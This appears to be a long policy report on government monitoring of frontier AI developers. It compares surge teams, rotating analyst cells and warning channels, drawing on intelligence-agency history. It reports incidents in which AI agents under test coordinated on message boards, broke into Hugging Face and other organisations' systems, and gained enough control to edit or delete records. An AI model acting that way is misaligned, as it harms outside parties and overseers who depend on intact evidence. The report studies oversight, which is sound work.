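The last row may be the most realistic, since the reserve would draw on people with private-sector salaries. If their employers kept paying them, the government would pay less, but the employers would want something in return. Clearances would add a smaller sum. A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 180 people would cost at least $900,000. IFP's estimates put the annual cost of two or three permanent technical staff at roughly the same amount.

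Computing can cost more than staff. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, or over $22,000 for each person-day on site. OpenAI provided this free. A government team would have to budget for it or accept free use from the company it was investigating.

No one knows how often a surge team would be needed. By the count given earlier, developers disclosed about 15 cases between July and October in which an agent's unauthorised actions reached an outside party, a rate of about 45 a year. Most were too small to need sixty people. If one in ten did, the team would be activated four or five times a year, and a permanent unit would be cheaper under every assumption in the table. If only one in fifty did, the team would be activated about once a year and would be cheaper than a permanent unit under all but the last assumption.

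### Three days in July

Even if a surge team cost nothing, it would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which escalated in about 30 hours. According to METR's timeline, agents found working Hugging Face passwords at about 09:40 on 10 July. Before 05:00 the next day, one of them had tricked a Hugging Face server into returning files, and by about 16:00 that afternoon another was running its own commands on the company's machines. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

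If every clearance and contract had been in place, a surge team able to start within a day of OpenAI tracing the attack would have arrived on 21 July, eight days before the real team began work. Starting earlier might have preserved evidence or let OpenAI warn other developers sooner, but Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in because the attack had ended on 13 July.

Those eight days could matter in another case, because a model's stolen weights can spread further every day and agents that are still running can destroy records. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the service to edit or delete messages. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the copy in any important way, but it can't be sure.

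A temporary team could have been in place before the attack only if somebody had scheduled it for a particular date, as the US government did for New Year 2000. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a few people assigned to watch the first week could have seen 53 agents post more than 1,100 messages to a new message board in three hours on the night of 8 July. Developers know when they will start a large training run or switch off a model's safeguards for a test, so they could give notice of those dates. Somebody would still have to recognise which dates were dangerous, and the people at OpenAI who approved the July restart did not recognise that it was.

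## What is gained and lost by rotating the analysts?

A rotating cell is a compromise between a surge team, whose members take their knowledge with them when it dissolves, and a standing unit, whose staff may grow too close to the company they watch. The cell's chief and one or two record-keepers stay while the borrowed analysts rotate.

### Who lends the analysts

A cell that monitored a frontier AI developer would probably borrow analysts from intelligence agencies, national laboratories and the agency that defends critical infrastructure, and each would have to give up someone useful. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes bitter disputes over such loans at the National Counterterrorism Center, which the US government created in 2004 to pool intelligence on terrorism. The center had no permanent analysts at first and kept asking the CIA for more. Clement, a CIA manager,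 likens one negotiation he sat in on to hand-to-hand combat.

The CIA eventually agreed to send the center a set number of new recruits for their first two years, after which they would return. This let the CIA keep its experienced people. But new recruits know hardly anyone at the CIA, so the center presumably gained fewer useful contacts than it would have from veterans.

Officers going on loan to another agency want to know who will supervise them, who will write their performance reviews and how the move will affect their careers. Some at the CIA thought a posting to the center would end their careers. After Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies in 2004, officers had to spend a year in another agency to be promoted to the senior ranks, which gave ambitious people a reason to go.

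Who writes the analyst's performance review also affects the quality of the work. If the home agency writes it, the analyst has a reason not to embarrass the agency, but if the cell's chief writes it, the home agency can ignore it in promotion decisions. A sensible loan agreement would have the chief write the review, require the home agency to count it toward promotion, and guarantee the analyst a comparable job afterwards.

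### Why rotate at all?

Agencies rotate people to prevent capture, bring in current technical knowledge, and connect a cell with the bodies that must act on its warnings. These purposes call for different tour lengths.

Preventing capture requires only an upper limit on how long an analyst watches one developer, like the seven years that nuclear inspectors may spend at one plant. For an AI developer, a limit of three or four years would probably be enough. Much shorter tours add little protection if capture can set in within weeks, as one New York Fed employee claimed. Analysts can also rotate without leaving the cell. Someone who has watched OpenAI for three years could switch to Google, which would break the attachment to OpenAI while keeping most of the skill.

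Technical knowledge goes out of date much faster. An engineer who left a developer eighteen months ago may never have used its current training methods, so an engineer's tour should last perhaps a year or a little more.

Tours of one or two years seem about right for building links with other agencies. An analyst on loan knows whom to call at their home agency and what to ask for. One of Clement's former colleagues at the National Security Agency (NSA) knew integration was working when an NSA officer on loan to the CIA called and yelled at him because the NSA wasn't sharing. The analyst also has to go home eventually, because the cell can call its former members for years afterwards. A cell of twelve would have 60 former members after five years of one-year tours, but only 30 with two-year tours.

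A cell could set different terms for different staff, keeping engineers for about a year and agency analysts for two, and letting permanent staff stay provided they occasionally switch which developer they monitor.

### The CIA's Red Cell

Within two days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, CIA director George Tenet set up a small team to challenge accepted views. According to an account on the blog Isegoria, its first members included no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist. Most were CIA analysts, some junior, and they worked with an NSA analyst and a CIA officer who had run spies. They wrote three-page memos with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave", which speculated about what bin Laden might be thinking.

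Clement writes that analysts from other agencies have since done rotational tours in the Red Cell, but he mentions no fixed length. CIA analyst Mark Henshaw spent three years there, according to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*.

There is little evidence of what the Red Cell achieved. It was still working in 2021 and had expanded from terrorism to most of the CIA's subjects, so successive directors must have thought it worth keeping. Philip Mudd, a senior manager in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, didn't object to its memos but used to ask what he was supposed to do with them. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts that an earlier CIA director, William Colby, wanted a formal way to challenge analysts' conclusions, but the agencies never put one in place.

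A team of challengers could be useful alongside a monitoring unit, but challengers who don't know the systems can't do the monitoring themselves. Challengers are also most useful while they are new, because after two years they will have absorbed many of the views they came to question.

### The Balkan Task Force

In June 1992, as war spread through Bosnia, CIA director Robert Gates created the Interagency Balkan Task Force. According to an internal CIA memo, *Establishment of Interagency Balkan Task Force* (1992), the team would at first work from about five in the morning until eight at night. It began as a surge team, but the crisis lasted so long that the team became the longest-running task force in the CIA's history and in practice resembled a rotating cell.

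Two of its former chiefs, Daniel Wagner and Norman Schindler, describe it in the CIA's *Bosnia Intelligence and the Clinton Presidency*. The CIA supplied the chief and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied a deputy. The State Department's intelligence bureau declined to take part, saying it was short of people.

In the first year, most of the analysts stayed at their old desks. Their managers kept giving them other work, so they felt they were answering to two chains of command, and the DIA's analysts put their own agency's priorities first. The task force also lacked a reliable record of each military unit's location and weapons, because the Yugoslav army had broken up into rival forces. The DIA had to start building one during the war.

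By January 1994, when Schindler's time there began, representatives of the main agencies sat in the same room. A White House official once called to ask whether the Serbs were shelling Sarajevo, which would have been grounds for airstrikes. Everyone in the office could hear the call, and the representatives began checking with their home agencies. One soon came back with convincing evidence that the report of shelling was wrong, and the White House stopped discussing military action. Schindler thinks the agency with this evidence might otherwise never have realised it mattered.

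The military record was also useful. When the United Nations and NATO banned heavy weapons around Sarajevo, the American military estimated that about 100 remained, based on those it had seen. The task force estimated hundreds because it knew what the Yugoslav army had kept in the area, and its view eventually prevailed.

Former chiefs have an obvious interest in telling such stories, but they are candid about the failings. Schindler was the fourth chief in under twenty months. Wagner had served on three task forces, none with written procedures, and recommended that the CIA keep a checklist and revise it after every crisis.

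### Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre

Britain's version, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), is permanent. It opened in June 2003 at the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service. It analyses intelligence on international terrorism and sets the threat level. MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)* says that the centre's staff come from 16 departments and agencies, and that a board under the Cabinet Office checks whether the centre gives departments what they need. The document doesn't mention how long the postings last or who writes the reviews.

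The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2007–2008* records that about 20 people from Defence Intelligence, which had nearly 450 analysts, worked at JTAC. The committee, made up of members of parliament, saw the centre's focus on immediate threats as one of its main strengths. It objected when the government added a team to study how people become extremists, and wanted that team moved elsewhere. An AI cell could lose its focus in the same way if ministers asked it to study AI's effect on jobs because it had the experts.

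JTAC's record is mixed. In May 2005 it lowered the general threat level, and six weeks later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The parliamentary committee concluded in 2006 that the decision had been reasonable given the intelligence available. Bringing 16 organisations together can't produce information that none of them has. The government evidently liked the design, because in 2017 it opened a similar centre for threats from foreign states, which MI5 describes in *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*.

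### What became of TRAINS

The American equivalent for AI is looser. In November 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. They would develop tests together, assess risks and attack models to find their weaknesses.

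TRAINS is closer to a committee than to a rotating cell. The announcement doesn't mention analysts leaving their own agencies for a fixed time, so TRAINS may well have the same problem the Balkan Task Force had early on, when its members' main jobs were elsewhere.

The taskforce did grow, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. CAISI said that month that evaluators from across government could take part in its tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials, including the national cyber director, later told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and to withdraw its May announcement of new agreements with developers. Some officials complained that a new executive order would have another group do what CAISI was already doing.

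Geller (2026) points out in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA is also missing from the new White House task force on AI. Experts fear that its absence will make it harder to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. TRAINS may be continuing out of sight, but the public has no results to judge it by.

### The arithmetic of turnover

Suppose a new analyst starts with no useful output and improves at a steady rate, reaching full output after six months. Average output over those months is half of the full rate, so the cell loses three months of work each time a new analyst arrives. Average output is therefore 50% of the full rate over a six-month tour, 75% over a one-year tour and 87.5% over a two-year tour. For any tour of *T* months, where *T* is at least six, the average is 1 − 3 ÷ *T*.

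Staggering the tours doesn't change the averages, but it avoids the sharpest drops in output. If a cell of twelve analysts on one-year tours replaces everyone on the same day, its output falls to zero and takes six months to recover. If it replaces one analyst a month, its output stays between 71% and 79%.

The cell can also help newcomers learn faster. Suppose each newcomer arrives a month before the predecessor leaves and inherits a written baseline and a list of open questions, and that this halves the learning period to three months. The cell then loses a month and a half of work per arrival, plus half a month that the predecessor spends teaching.

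| Tour | No handover | Handover and written baseline | The same, if the baseline takes a tenth of everyone's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 1 year | 75% | 83% | 75% |
| 2 years | 87.5% | 92% | 82.5% |
| 3 years | 92% | 94% | 85% |

The last column shows that maintaining a baseline can take more time than it saves. If upkeep takes a tenth of everyone's time, a cell on one-year tours gains nothing from its baseline, and one on two-year tours produces less than it would without one. But a cell that doesn't keep a baseline may have to reconstruct one later. After misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes, the CIA assigned about ten full-time officers and ten part-time or short-term ones to review the intelligence back to the mid-1980s. They had to build a huge timeline to find where the analysis had changed.

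The calculation so far favours long tours because it leaves out the ageing of technical knowledge. If ageing knowledge also reduces an analyst's output by 2.5% of its original value each month, the average is 61% for a one-year tour and 58% for a two-year tour, and the best length is about fifteen months. If the loss is 1% a month, the best length is about two years. Nobody has measured these rates for people who monitor AI developers, but a cell could estimate its own by giving new and experienced analysts the same past cases.

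### Analysts on loan from AI companies

AI companies' own engineers have the most current knowledge, but they also have the strongest conflicts of interest. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that groups responding to reports of dangerous AI include staff rotated in from the developers, with recusal rules to keep each group independent of the company whose report it is handling.

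Recusal means taking no part in cases that involve one's own employer. It reduces the risk that an engineer on loan from OpenAI might go easy on colleagues or warn them about an inquiry, but it also prevents the cell from using the engineer on the systems that he or she knows best. Rivals would also object to an OpenAI employee reading their logs, so the engineer might be unable to work on any developer's confidential records.

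The engineer could still do some valuable work, such as explaining how training runs usually fail, designing searches for other analysts to run, and building tests for released models. Cases that involve several companies would be harder. If one contractor's mistake affects both Anthropic and Meta, an analyst on loan from Anthropic would have to drop out as soon as somebody notices the connection, even though that analyst may have been the most likely to notice it.

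People who hope to join a company later can be as conflicted as those on loan from it, though the evidence is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator and found that those who left for private law firms had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. An analyst who hopes to work for the developer they monitor seems more like the patent examiners, since a developer has less reason than a law firm to reward aggression.

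A cooling-off rule makes people wait before they take such a job. Congress imposed one on senior bank examiners in 2004, after the examiner who had led the supervision of Riggs Bank retired and went to work there. Anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in government can't work for that bank for a year. Most federal employees face weaker limits: they can usually take the job but may not represent the new employer before the government on matters they handled. Under those limits, an analyst who had stayed out of a developer's cases while negotiating a job with it could start there immediately after leaving the cell.

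The bank rule would suit analysts whom the cell hires, but not analysts on loan, who are supposed to return to their employers. Making them wait a year would in effect require them to resign. The cell could instead rely on strict recusal and have each employer agree to keep returned analysts out of its dealings with the cell for a year.

All these rules make it harder to recruit analysts. O'Brien and colleagues list conflict-of-interest limits among the things that already slow the government's hiring of AI experts. Many engineers also own shares in their employers, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Past work at a developer can also be a political risk. Collin Burns apparently lost the directorship of CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic.

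The government could pay engineers while they are banned from working for developers. A cell with four engineers on one-year tours would spend $1 million a year, a tenth of CAISI's appropriation, if it paid each of them $250,000, roughly the federal pay ceiling, for the year after their tour. Limiting the ban to developers whose cases the engineer had handled would let some of them take other jobs during that year, which would save part of the money. Two-year tours would halve the cost, but the engineers are hired for their knowledge of the newest systems, and they would know less about those in the second year.

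## How does a warning reach someone who can act on it?

Even a monitoring unit with good analysts needs a reporting line, a route by which its findings reach someone with the power to act. Companies need one too. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Grabo thought that a warning did not exist until a policymaker had received it and knew that it was a warning. By that standard, OpenAI had not warned anyone until its email reached a policymaker who recognized it as a warning.

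### From finding to decision

The sender of a warning has to verify the finding, state how confident they are, choose a recipient, say what the recipient must decide and by when, and record the answer. If each of these five steps works nine times in ten and the failures are unrelated, only 59% of warnings complete all five.

Verification can take too long. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. One quick check against an independent source is often enough for a first warning. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked data from the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, and within minutes they knew that the alarm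 was false.

Senders often state their confidence in words that readers interpret differently. In 1951 American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose office produced the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official told Kent he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

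Addressing a warning to the right people doesn't guarantee they will see it. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported that an "inordinate number" of people of interest were attending Arizona flight schools. The 9/11 Commission found that he had addressed his memo to the managers of two relevant headquarters units, and that neither saw it until after the attacks. A sender therefore has to confirm receipt, preferably by talking to the recipient.

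Recipients who read a warning may still not know what to do about it. Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article on intelligence failures that the leaders who received the analysis made the worst mistakes more often than the analysts who wrote it. Leaders hear many warnings, and acting on any of them has drawbacks. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared successful surprise attacks with plots that authorities stopped, and concluded that broad warnings of a growing threat are fairly easy to produce but seldom prevent attacks. Leaders tended to act when the intelligence was specific and they already took the threat seriously. A monitoring unit can't do much about a leader's beliefs, but it can say which training run it is worried about, what would be lost by pausing and when it will be too late to pause.

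The last step, recording the official's answer, is easy to skip because the warning has already gone out. The monitors at Lehman Brothers had a good record of the bank's failed tests, but no official had to write down what they had decided to do about those failures. A written refusal also helps the unit, which can go back to the official if the reason for refusing no longer holds.

### The briefing of 6 August 2001

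On 6 August 2001, at his ranch in Texas, President George W. Bush received an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was part of the President's Daily Brief, a classified digest that the CIA then prepared for him and a few senior officials. According to the 9/11 Commission, the article was the 36th item that year about bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the United States. CIA analysts wrote it because Bush had asked whether any of the summer's threats pointed to the United States.

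Most of the article was about bin Laden's intentions and plots since 1997. At the end, the analysts wrote that the FBI had noticed suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, including recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. They also wrote that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden.

Critics say President Bush ignored a warning. The heading was clear enough, and two of the analysts told the commission they had wanted to convey that the threat was current and serious. The commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers again discussed a possible al-Qaeda attack in the United States before 11 September.

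Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, told the commission that the article was historical and contained no new threat information. It gave no date, target or method that anyone could have acted on. Bush said he already knew al-Qaeda was dangerous and that he was heartened to read about the 70 investigations.

The article's most concrete statements turned out to be misleading. The FBI had interviewed the men who photographed the New York buildings and concluded that they were behaving like tourists, so mentioning them made the threat look more immediate than the evidence justified. The figure of 70 made the response look stronger than it was, because it counted every individual in a case as a separate investigation and included a dead person and several cases that the FBI had already closed. A call to the FBI might have corrected both points.

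An earlier warning had a quicker effect. On 4 December 1998 the CIA told President Clinton that bin Laden was preparing to hijack American aircraft. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, called the agencies together the same day. They agreed to put New York's airports on maximum security that weekend, and four days later the aviation regulator ordered airlines there to screen passengers more strictly. No hijacking followed, though it is unclear whether there was ever a plot. The warning named a method and pointed to a city, and Clarke, who was just below the President, had the authority to summon the agencies and some idea of what to ask them for.

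Bush could have asked what the 70 investigations had found, or told the agencies to report in a week on how they were protecting domestic targets, even though Rice was right that the August article described no particular plot. The commission concluded that the domestic agencies had neither direction nor a plan that summer. The analysts couldn't easily have supplied either, because by custom the CIA does not recommend policy. But they could have listed the available options and the drawbacks of each without recommending one, which would have made it harder to read the article as history.

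### The Super Intelligence Force

Rice is now an outside participant in the Super Intelligence Force, the newest American body for AI warnings, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* notes that the name comes from an executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Since the order, the US executive branch has used "super intelligence", or SI, for what nearly everyone else calls AI, including systems much less capable than people.

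Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He has also been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to his office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The Force submits its findings directly to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

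The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that started a 120-day review with a deadline of 12 February 2027. The Force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

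Michael is designing a system through which developers would give the government early notice of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The charter also raises the question of whether developers should be legally required to notify the government. Two days after the meeting, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). However, Stan cites a Bloomberg report that participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting itself.

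On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate the department's AI cases and be its main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that when the task force asks, prosecutors are to notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges, except in an emergency. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports on a later meeting between officials and the AI companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. The companies committed to having internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. An independent committee to supervise those teams is supposed to meet by 31 January.

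Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can replace enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress's authority, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. A president can dissolve a body like this as easily as he created it. The review will end under a new Congress, in which Democrats have won majorities, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Any recommendation that needs legislation will therefore need support from the party most sceptical of the task force.

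Clayton answers that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that developers are responsible when their products hack a website. He expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and cites the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve. Joseph Alm, a Homeland Security official, made a similar case in August, before the Force existed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he argued that frequent conversations between officials and AI executives would prevent more crises than regulation would, because even the smartest people don't know where the technology is going.

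Conversation is quicker than writing a regulation, but executives can pass on only what they know. In June, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what their agents' messages meant. Clayton's claim about responsibility is also more convincing as a promise than as a description of the law. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions.

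The Force has no legal power of its own over a developer, but several of its leaders do in their other jobs. The trade commission can issue subpoenas, and the Pentagon can cancel contracts. This makes the Force a better place to send a warning than its critics suggest, at least while the President takes an interest. According to iDNES.cz, Trump doesn't share experts' fears about losing control of AI and says that nobody can hold back its development. An official who warns him about losing control will first have to change his mind.

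### Ministries and regulators

| Body | Route for a serious finding | What it can compel | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Its leaders, then the chief of staff and the President | Nothing itself; its members' agencies have powers | Press statements and news reports |
| CAISI | The director of NIST, then the Commerce Secretary; also informal reports to the White House | Nothing | Guidance, but no longer its research |
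| UK AISI | Officials in its ministry, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | Nothing | Many of its test results |
| EU AI Office | The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, then the Commission | Documents, access to models, corrective measures and fines | The existence of some inquiries, with few details |

CAISI's formal route is shorter than it was because the director of NIST happens to be the centre's acting head too. A worrying test result would normally go from the director to the Commerce Secretary, who has many other concerns, including trade. The informal reports to the White House are quicker, but they depend on personal contacts and can stop when staff change. Like CAISI's, UK AISI's findings go to a department whose job includes promoting AI. Its minister can raise a finding with the prime minister or call the developer, but can't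 order the developer to do anything just because the institute is worried.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects few large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

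The office has used these powers slowly. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, so the Commission must have known about the Hugging Face attack by 21 July. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests on 29 August, to developers it has mostly not named. It sent requests about the incidents in October, after consulting a panel of scientists on the 9th, more than eleven weeks after OpenAI's notice.

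The Commission says that it has only asked for information and is assessing the replies, though some outlets describe the October requests as an investigation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January.

The regulator may also have to defend its jurisdiction. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* think it doesn't cover these incidents. A Commission official replied that the act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A court may have to decide, and in an emergency a developer could refuse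 an urgent demand by arguing that the act doesn't apply.

### A weekly council

In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposes a different channel, a weekly meeting between technical leaders from the frontier developers and the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence is, and what they should do now if it were true.

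Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the main gaps and concrete steps. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or raise the gravest risks with the President. The author says this needs no new agency or law. As a precedent, she cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up while she worked there and through which competing companies shared information on threats. She concedes that the collaborative was imperfect and lacked the regular schedule and the power to force decisions that she wants for the council.

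The council would have met about six times between the first sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet in late May and the attack in July. If OpenAI had described the agents' messages at one of those meetings, an official might have asked the company to delay its next hacking tests. The council would have been much less useful once the attack began, because the main escalation took about 30 hours. A weekly meeting would have had an 18% chance of falling within that period (30 of the week's 168 hours). A duty officer would have to receive warnings between meetings.

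The companies' presence is the harder problem, because their staff know the most but would be helping to write assessments of their own employers in front of competitors. Part of each meeting should probably take place without them. Asking the same question every week could also lead participants to raise alarms because they are expected to, as happened with the KGB's fortnightly reports, though the requirement to list the evidence against each scenario should help.

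### Who should get the warning?

A direct channel to the head of government is attractive because that person can overrule everyone else, but they have little time. Reports about al-Qaeda reached the President 36 times by early August 2001 without producing a plan to protect targets at home. The 1998 warning worked better because Clarke could turn it into instructions to airports.

A regulator can act without the head of government's attention, and it keeps its powers after an election. It can also act quickly. The American nuclear regulator, which had clear powers over running plants, closed Peach Bottom about a week after a tip. The EU AI Office has started slowly, and its powers over a model in testing are unclear. A sensible arrangement would send an urgent warning first to an official who can already order the necessary action. If that official refused or didn't answer, the unit could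 go to the head of government's office. Officials would know the unit had this right, even though it would rarely use it.

A developer whose agent breaks into another company can already report it to several government bodies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes channels to NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, as well as the system that Michael is building. California has its own reporting rules, as do New York and Illinois from January, and the deadlines differ. A developer that operates in Europe may also have to tell the AI Office.

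Sending a warning to more people makes it more likely that somebody acts, unless each recipient leaves it to the others. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, and one participant seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. The other listeners were recordings. If they had been real students who behaved in the same way and independently of one another, adding listeners would have made almost no difference to the chance that at least one went for help, which would have been 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five.

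The CIA cables about the hijackers, which dozens of people read, suggest that officials can also leave a warning for someone else to act on, even though they have a duty to respond that students in a laboratory don't. A unit can avoid this by naming one person who must answer by a certain time and a deputy who takes over if they don't. Everyone else gets a copy marked for information. Developers would similarly benefit from a single form that goes to every authority entitled to it and names the one in charge.

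### Secret or public

Some secrecy is necessary because a warning may describe an unfixed security hole. Secrecy can also encourage frankness. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed in an incident, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), fears that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown.

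The Force could easily discourage the early and candid reports it wants, because one of its partners is a Justice Department task force that organises prosecutions. American aviation deals with this conflict by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and remove their names. That works for learning about near misses, but an urgent warning has to identify the company. For urgent warnings, a promise not to use a company's report as evidence against it if the company reports promptly would work better, with exceptions for crimes and for companies that lie.

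Secrecy also hides inaction. The public couldn't judge the August 2001 article until the White House released it in April 2004. More recently, the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, as their noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Outside researchers had counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. But the Commission refused to say when it received the report (ABC Color, 2026, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*), so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly or only after the researchers had found the edits.

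Publicity can also make a reluctant company disclose an incident. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in an outside lab's test.

A unit could publish how many warnings it had sent, at what level, and how long officials took to answer. It could release the warnings themselves after a fixed delay. Britain similarly publishes its terrorism threat level but not the intelligence behind it. Publishing response times would put pressure on officials without telling a hacker anything useful.

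### Actions agreed in advance

An alert level helps only if people know what to do when it changes. The United States had a public terrorism alert scale with five colours from 2002 until the government abolished it in 2011. The level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and most people did not know what to do differently when it rose to orange.

American stock exchanges have a better system. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The exchanges set these thresholds when markets were calm, so nobody has to argue about them during a panic. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

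A monitoring unit and a developer could agree on something similar. The table below defines each level by the chance of a serious incident. The thresholds assume that missing an incident would do 49 times as much harm as a needless level 1 response, three times as much as a needless level 2 response and just as much as a needless level 3 response.

| Level | Chance of an incident | Action | Who decides | If nobody answers |
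|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% or more | The developer copies its logs and checkpoints and explains the sign within four hours | The unit's duty analyst | The unit calls the developer's head of security |
| 2 | 25% or more | The developer pauses the run for 24 hours | A named government official | The pause starts after two hours |
| 3 | 50% or more | The developer stops every run in the same sandbox, and the unit warns outside companies | The same official, who also informs the White House | The stop starts after one hour |

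Suppose the developer's network monitor records unexplained traffic from a sandbox at 01:10. With the illustrative rates used earlier for the monitoring of developers, one such sign means a 14% chance of an incident, which is level 1. At 03:20 a software supplier reports strange logins. The second sign is independent of the first, so the chance rises to 72%, and the unit sends this page:

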